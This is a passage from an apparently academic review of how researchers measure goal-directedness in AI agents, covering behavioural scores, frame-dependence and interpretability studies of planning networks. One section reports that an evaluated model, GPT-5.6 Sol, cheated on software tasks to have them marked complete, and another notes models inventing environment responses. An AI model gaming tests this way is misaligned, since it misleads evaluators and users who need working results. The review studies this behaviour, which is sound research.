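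We can partly distinguish these readings by checking whether one utility function fits every format. If one does, but with larger errors in some formats, the model may have a single ordering, and the observer's purpose could determine how much each error matters. The results on translation and labels look like this. If each format needs its own function, the second reading is more plausible. It is also more plausible for the results on simulated fear and prices, although in the price tests the models were judging someone else's preferences.

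In the writing experiment, the models' rankings of outcomes seemed to make no difference to how well they wrote. This result doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Better writing for low-ranked outcomes would have suggested a conflicting set of preferences. A ranking could be stable and still have little influence on what the model does, just as a person might have firm opinions about which painting in a museum is best but make no effort to protect it.

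The models may be maximising something else, such as how well they follow instructions. This would explain why they answered the survey when asked and wrote better when told to try hard, but not their preferences between outcomes, which the fitted utilities predict very well. Shah's objection applies here too, so we would need to test any such goal on behaviour we didn't use to propose it.

The tests with simulated fear seem to favour the second reading, but that reading still depends partly on the observer's interests, because we have to decide which prompts should leave a model's preferences unchanged. We wouldn't call an actor incoherent for refusing a gamble while playing a frightened character. But a safety engineer might reasonably require a model's preferences to stay the same under any prompt an attacker could write, including one that tells it to be afraid.

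## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers can measure an agent's goal-directedness by watching it act in an environment instead of asking what it prefers. Goal-directedness here means how well a goal, usually written as a utility function, explains or predicts what the agent does. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is close to an expected-utility maximiser, because each measure depends on assumptions, such as which goals the agent might have, and exact maximisers don't always get the highest scores.

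### Goals and reflexes

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" explanation lists what a system does in response to each input. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. For a thermostat, the device explanation ("start heating when the temperature drops below the target") is about as simple as the agent explanation ("keep the temperature near the target"). The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to explain as an agent, because its goal is just to win, while a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers.

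Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with walls, four coloured balloons, and a triangle that moved one square at a time. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it. An agent wanted to reach one particular balloon and took a best move towards it at each step, apart from occasional errors. Agents and devices started out equally probable, and Orseau and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to update on the triangle's path. Their figures imply these odds:

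| The triangle's path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

These odds don't measure how close the triangle came to maximising anything. A perfect maximiser would go straight to the magenta balloon, but the odds in favour of an agent are about a hundred times higher for the path with 30 wasted steps. This is probably because a longer path through a difficult maze is harder to explain by reflexes.

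The result also depends on whether we allow agents to switch goals. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation is favoured by about a trillion to 1 if agents must keep the same goal, but the agent explanation is favoured by about 700 trillion to 1 if they may sometimes switch. An expected-utility maximiser has one fixed utility function, so allowing switches strengthens the case that the triangle is an agent, but not that it is a maximiser.

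Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective and reflect the observer's background knowledge. They also point out that almost everything may look like an agent if we penalise devices for the time they take to compute but don't penalise agents for the time they take to find the best action. They suggest compensating for this by penalising complicated goals more heavily, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

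Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is a 90% chance of cheese on the right. If an experimenter changes this to a 90% chance of cheese on the left, and the mouse has the opportunity to learn about the change, it will start going left.

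By this test, most policies produced by reinforcement learning are not agents, because they stop adapting when training ends. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, and they also count the training process that produces a policy as one. This suggests that some of the goal-directedness people see in a trained system belongs to its training process. But this may not be true of every trained system, since a language model might adapt to a change described in its prompt without further training.

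### Predictive gain over chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They define an agent as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its actions are "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that it is optimising that function. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

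Agents make mistakes, so we need to know what an imperfect optimiser would do. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of acting that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible about the agent apart from how well it does. For a single decision, the resulting prediction is:

predicted probability of action a = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ sum of exp(β × U(b)) over every available action b

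Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and β is how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β is 0, the prediction is that the agent chooses at random. If β is very large, the prediction is that it almost always picks the best action. The agent's score is its average predictive gain over a random guess, using whichever β gives the largest gain:

MEG = average of [log₂(predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂(1 ÷ number of actions)]

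Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best β is about 2.2, which gives the better action a predicted probability of 90%. The average of the first logarithm is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. A random guess would average −1, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. An agent that always picked the better action would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

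Now suppose that both actions are worth the same. Every β then predicts a 50% chance of each, so the gain is zero whatever the agent does. Any behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function, but MEG is zero for such a function because it doesn't help predict behaviour. The scale of the utility function doesn't affect MEG, because doubling every utility and halving β gives the same predictions.

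However, β can also be negative. An agent that picked the worse action 90% of the time would score 0.53 bits too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad results are unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that we could give these agents a negative score instead. Without that change, an agent that always minimised a utility function would score the same as one that always maximised it.

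The scores also add up over decisions. An agent that faced ten decisions like the one above and chose correctly 90% of the time would score 5.3 bits, but an agent that faced three and chose correctly every time would score only 3. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that an agent isn't acting at random, and longer tasks provide more evidence. We could divide each score by the highest possible score for the task, but exact maximisers would still get different scores.

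MacDermott and colleagues found this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff by wind. They varied the size of the goal region and calculated an optimal policy for each size. Each policy perfectly maximised its own reward function, but its MEG for that function was lower when the goal region was larger. When the goal is easy to reach, many ways of acting do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

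They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. This time the scores stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest squares of the goal region, which made them look strongly directed towards those squares alone. So the utility function that best predicted a policy was not the one the policy was optimal for.

The observer also has to decide what the utility function may depend on. If it can depend directly on the agent's actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, for much the same reason that Shah's twitching creature counts as a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring utility over the states of the world that the actions produce. They note that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. But if the observer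 leaves out something the agent's goal depends on, the agent's score may be misleadingly low.

A high score for a goal doesn't show that it is the agent's ultimate goal, either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it looks at least as goal-directed towards those steps as towards the outcome. For example, suppose a delivery robot can affect a customer's happiness only by changing when the parcel arrives. It will score at least as high for arrival times as for happiness, even if it was built to make customers happy.

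### Performance relative to capability

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the necessary ability or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. The agent in that study was sensitive to task difficulty but robust to changes that kept difficulty the same.

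Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks, and towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. If the model's abilities would let it average 17 cm but it averages only 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A weaker model that averages 16.2 cm, the most its abilities allow, scores 1 although its towers are shorter.

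The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height |
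| Plan and execute | Work this out and build the towers, despite random changes to its actions and distracting text |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first |

To measure each model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues also tested it separately on the parts of these tasks, such as estimating the height of one block or building a specified arrangement. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

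They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and the researchers couldn't be certain that these two fell short.

All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

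Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed. Asking for more effort also helped in the writing experiment described earlier.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two further tests, which measured how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and how many times they measured a single block. Everitt and colleagues say this suggests that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model and somewhat independent of the task. The evidence is limited because every test involved blocks and several tests shared parts. Ideally, they would use hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often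 made up the environment's responses, so the results may not apply to newer systems.

Even if goal-directedness is a stable trait, the test measures it only relative to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep their outputs short. A model whose utility function depended on both the tower and the length of its answer might stop measuring at the right point according to that function, and still score below 1. A low score is therefore evidence that a model doesn't fully pursue the goal it was given, but not that it is far from maximising some other utility function.

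### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent's mistakes may tell us something about its goals that its overall performance does not. Hägele and colleagues divide error into two parts. In the simplest version, an agent's average squared error is

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the difference between its average result and the target, and variance is how much its results are spread out around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

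Suppose two robots are meant to deliver parcels at noon. One is always 10 minutes late. The other is 10 minutes early half the time and 10 minutes late the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 100. The late robot's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic robot's error is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

If the customer actually wanted the parcels at 12:10, the late robot makes no errors. The erratic robot's variance is still 100, but its bias² is now also 100, so its error-incoherence falls from 1 to 0.5. Changing the target changes the share of a robot's error that comes from variance, even though the variance itself stays the same. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with clear targets, such as multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks with automatic tests. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only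 how much the answers varied.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Difficulty can't fully explain this, although these questions were also harder. When the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, inconsistency made up a much larger share of the error in the group with more reasoning, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

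When the researchers let models reason more, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make models less consistent. Perhaps models reason for unusually long when they are already confused. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced variance without affecting bias, but an agent that acts in the real world often can't undo its actions and try again.

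The larger Qwen3 models tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions but had lower error-incoherence on easy ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error.

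Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a system moving further from the ideal. For instance, if one network has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 15, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.75 even though both kinds of error are smaller. Low error-incoherence isn't strong evidence of a goal either. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will make the same mistake every time without pursuing anything.

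### Mice without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their cases involve a mouse in a maze, an example that MacDermott and colleagues also use.

If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. MEG is zero for both because neither mouse can affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so strictly speaking the result means that all behaviour is equally goal-directed, not that none of it is.

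In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think whether MEG handles this case may depend on what we mean by affecting a utility function. We can calculate the score without settling this. Both moves lead to the same utility, as in the example with two equally good actions, so the score is zero.

These cases aren't a serious problem, because the mouse may still want cheese when its score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does. Still, the cases show that a score describes an agent in a particular environment, so the score isn't intrinsic in the stricter sense.

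Their argument about how precisely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player who wants to win may play just like one who wants to win by a wide margin. We can rule out some possibilities by replacing the cheese with olives, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. This problem arose in the cliff experiment, where policies that were optimal for reaching a large region looked as if they were aiming for a few squares within it.

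This makes it hard to say exactly what an agent's goal is, but perhaps not how close the agent is to maximising it. We only need to choose between plausible versions of the goal if they give very different scores, and in that case we may not be able to tell which to choose from the behaviour we have observed.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that other agents complicate the measurement. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To find out, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is a good reason to doubt scores from models with only one agent. But Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent, and that these measures can be useful if researchers are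 open about their assumptions.

### Four choices that make up a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that we must make a choice before we can establish each of these, and the four choices form a frame.

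| Condition | What we have to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as part of the system | A person's stick might be part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causes and effects to include in our model | A wall falls over, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| Goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat always sets a room to 20°, as if that were its aim |
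| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

Abel and colleagues base their argument about the source of action on work by Kenton and colleagues, who can identify agents from experiments on a system's causes and effects. Kenton and colleagues note that their results depend on which variables the causal model includes, so one person might find an agent where another, using different variables, found none. Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on the well-known result that a reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour.

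Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. They go further and repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The examples give good reason to think that we need a frame, but not that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues argue, for instance, that many systems count as adaptive in one frame and not in another. Their claim could be true even if one frame were much better than the other.

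Some utility functions are bad for predicting an agent. A constant one, for example, has a MEG of zero whether an engineer or a regulator uses it. Abel and colleagues recognise that people use principles such as simplicity to exclude goals like this, and they regard these principles as extra commitments that behaviour alone doesn't supply. That is true, but the principles can still be good ones.

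The question changes depending on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat on its own doesn't adapt when its heater starts to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together do. These claims don't conflict, because they are about different systems. Our interests determine which system we ask about, but not whether that system adapts. To predict how cold the room will be tonight, we should consider the thermostat alone, but to explain why thermostats usually keep rooms warm, we should include the designers.

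We can also make mistakes within a frame. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses actions using those predictions. Because the actor only follows the critic's predictions, a modeller might treat the critic as the only agent. She would then conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong. Their method finds two agents, and they also give a less detailed model that treats the whole system as one. So a modeller may be able to choose between one agent and two, but she can't leave out the actor.

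Several good frames seem to remain after we exclude the bad ones, and this is enough to make claims about agency evaluation-relative. But the choice of frame isn't entirely arbitrary if there is a defensible principle for making it. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles are defensible, and they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. Even with such a principle, the choice might be interest-relative, because different frames might better predict the things that different people care about.

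For a learned agent, training might supply part of the frame. For example, training adjusts a particular set of numbers, which suggests a boundary around the network that contains them. Which numbers were adjusted is a fact about the system's history that doesn't depend on an observer. But developers often put a language model inside software that saves notes, runs tools and calls the model many times. This boundary may be too narrow if we want to predict what the whole system will do.

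### One evaluation with three results

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

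METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It also calculated the result in two other ways, and R&D World gives all three figures:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

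METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the tests' reliable range. METR was measuring what the model could do, not how closely it resembled a maximiser, so using the result to illustrate the dispute about frames is an interpretation.

On that interpretation, each way of treating the cheating attempts assumes a goal. A cheating attempt is a failure if the goal is to do the task as intended, but one that works is a success if the goal is to have the task marked as complete. METR's usual rule makes sense for people who use a model to write software, because they need the software to work. But a security team might reasonably want to know how often the model can get a task marked as complete by any means.

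We can't tell from any of the three figures which goal, if any, the model was pursuing. Researchers could investigate this by closing the loopholes and telling the model they had done so. It might then do the tasks properly, give up, or look for new loopholes. This would be a version of the test Kenton and colleagues propose, because it changes what the model's actions can achieve and checks whether the model adapts.

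## Evidence from inside trained networks

Two systems can behave identically but work very differently. Suppose one delivery robot looks up the best route in a table covering every combination of weather, traffic and parcel. Another stores the probability of a crash on each road and the utility of each outcome, calculates the expected utility of every route, and takes the one with the highest. Both robots always take the same routes, so they score the same on any measure of behaviour, but only the second seems to maximise expected utility internally.

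This suggests a structural criterion. An agent approximates an expected-utility maximiser if it contains approximate counterparts of beliefs, values and a comparison of options, and the comparison determines what it does. If we could use this criterion to determine how close an agent is to such a maximiser without choosing a measure, closeness would be intrinsic to the agent.

An engineer can make the planning robot take riskier routes all over the city by changing the utility of a crash from −50 to −20. The other robot has no such number, so she would have to rewrite its table entry by entry to get the same effect. Researchers apply the same idea to trained networks by altering one part and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should if that part were a belief, a value or a plan.

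A trained network is unlikely to be a pure lookup table. If a city has 50 streets and each can be open or closed, a table covering every combination needs about a million billion entries. But a network could save space by using rules of thumb that involve no planning, so ruling out a table doesn't show that the network plans.

### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

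Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1.

A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to work out these estimates from the agent's choices alone. If the real probability is P, then

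error in the estimate ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.9, the bound works out as follows:

| Depth of goals | Agent's success rate, as a share of the best possible | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 0.141 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.045 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.014 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.042 |

Perhaps most surprisingly, the last row shows that even an agent that usually fails must encode a fairly accurate model if it can sometimes complete very long sequences.

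In the proof, we offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how likely a gate is to open when a robot presses a button. We tell the robot to press the button ten times and give it a choice of two goals: that the gate opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. The robot's actions reveal which goal it is pursuing. If the real probability is 0.7, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success and "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore pursues "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. By finding where it switches, we learn that the probability is around 0.7, much as we could learn someone's credence by offering her bets at different odds. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

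Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that choose randomly, and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

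The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

The theorem supports one part of the structural criterion, since a world model is a plausible counterpart of beliefs. But it doesn't distinguish the planning robot from the robot with a table, because the method uses only the agent's choices and would recover the same model from any table that achieved the same goals well enough. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

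The range of goals is also a chosen evaluation. A perfect maximiser that cares only about delivering parcels and ignores all instructions would fail at most of the goals in the theorem, so the theorem wouldn't imply that it has a world model. The choice is less restrictive than this example suggests, because the proof needs only a small set of goals and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets would work too, but someone still has to specify the tasks before we can say that the agent is good at them.

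A world model isn't a utility function either, and in the theorem the goal comes from outside the agent. Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal, and their method uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. Because the goal is an input, we can't use the theorem to discover what an agent wants.

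### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it uses a model of the future. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. They studied it without the separate search program that Leela normally uses. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move.

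"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. It kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela did not, since these seemed likely to require looking ahead. The experiment made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. It then ran the network on the original position again, but replaced the internal activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the changed position. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the winning move, the replaced activity must have mattered.

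As expected, the square where the winning move lands was important. So was the square where Leela's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity on that square reduced the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues also found the most important square other than these two and the one they had changed. Replacing the activity there reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

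They also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The connection's strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, yet in more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the later move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

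This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses that representation to choose its current one. It isn't evidence that the network compares options, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network processes several possible lines, and positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions.

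### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play by reinforcement learning without being given an explicit model of the game.

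Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the agent's activity for that one square and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board but not the agent's activity.

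When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths also changed as the agent computed. In one example, the agent started with an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. The researchers could steer the agent into carrying out different plans by altering these internal ones.

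This evidence comes closer to meeting the structural criterion than the chess study did, because the agent seems to reject bad plans as well as represent good ones. But the probes tested for the agent's upcoming actions, not for a measure of how good each plan is. An agent might discard blocked routes by a simple rule without assigning every plan a utility.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

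Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but its final output was a different move. Nearly the same selection rules gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

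Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position and is the nearest thing the network has to a utility function. When they applied this output to the position after each move, it rated the winning move above the network's actual choice in 97% of forgotten puzzles.

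So in these puzzles Leela has reasonable counterparts of beliefs about the future and of values. But it doesn't meet the last part of the criterion, because it doesn't choose the move that is best by its own estimates.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network forgot these puzzles because it favoured safe moves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. They altered the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change added 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

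Leela's last layer overrides many correct solutions in these puzzles, but it makes the network a much better player overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268 and the version without the last layer had a rating of only 1,670. Whether the last layer brings Leela closer to being a maximiser therefore depends on whether we care more about winning games or about how closely its moves follow its look-ahead.

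The answer also depends on whether we count the search program as part of the system. With enough time, the full engine, which includes the search, solves forgotten puzzles. It also fits the structural criterion better than the network alone does, because the search explicitly explores lines of play and favours those with better predicted results. But programmers wrote the search, so we learn little from it about what training produces.

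### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal in grids with walls. A probe recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, the map placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions.

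The researchers then worked out the best move on this internal map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map. Many of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible choices based on inaccurate beliefs. A purely behavioural score would not distinguish these from other mistakes.

However, the model's moves fitted the map slightly less well than they fitted the real grid (82.5% against about 87%). We would expect the opposite if the map captured the model's beliefs. The researchers suggest this may be because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal. Most of their interventions also failed. Changing the activity at a single layer, in the places where the probes had read the map, didn't change what the model did. Interventions worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only in certain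 other places. We therefore have weaker evidence that this model uses its map than that Leela uses its look-ahead.

The map also shows only where the goal is, not how much the model values reaching it. One result suggests its values may not be simple. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Keys could have some value for the model, or it could just have a habit of moving towards them.

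### Can a classifier detect goals?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness in general instead of looking for one particular goal. They generate policies in three ways:

- They pick a policy at random.
- They pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
- They do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost all its reward in a few situations, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

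They regard each method as producing more goal-directed policies than the one before. They then train a classifier to tell which of two methods produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the policy's score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

In small simulated environments, the most useful clue for telling random policies from optimal ones was whether a policy tended to stay in the same state. Random policies did this more often, while optimal ones kept more options open. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every word or symbol and others on only one or ten chosen at random. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity correctly ranked these groups by how much feedback they had received, even when the models had trained on a different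 set of problems.

It is unclear what this classifier detects. Training on one symbol at a time resembles a sparse reward, but a model trained this way needn't pursue any goal, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise traces of a training method. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is difficult to establish which systems are goal-directed, and they base their definition on Dennett's intentional stance.

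Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes of this kind because researchers label some examples as goal-directed, train the probe on them, and hope that it will generalise. Without an exact criterion for having a goal, we can't check whether it has generalised correctly. If we had labelled different examples, we would have trained a different probe, which might have been just as accurate on those examples.

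They also argue that different systems, or even different parts of the same system, can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. Probes trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

This experiment casts less doubt on the studies of Leela and the Sokoban agent than it seems to. If we reorder the units in one of a network's middle layers and keep each unit's connections, their weights move to new places but the network computes exactly the same thing, so it is not surprising that a probe struggles to read a task from a list of weights. The two earlier studies each trained probes on the activity of a single network while it was working. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the failure may reflect the limits of their probes.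 Their argument still gives us reason to doubt that a probe trained on one system will work on another.

### Whether intervention answers the objection

Causal intervention is the natural reply to the worry about labels. Suppose a researcher labels a pattern of activity "the plan to push this box left" and then strengthens the pattern. Her label has no effect on the agent, so if the agent then pushes the box left, the pattern has the role she claimed for it, whatever her reasons for looking. An intervention can also fail to produce the predicted behaviour, as most of those on GPT-OSS-20B did.

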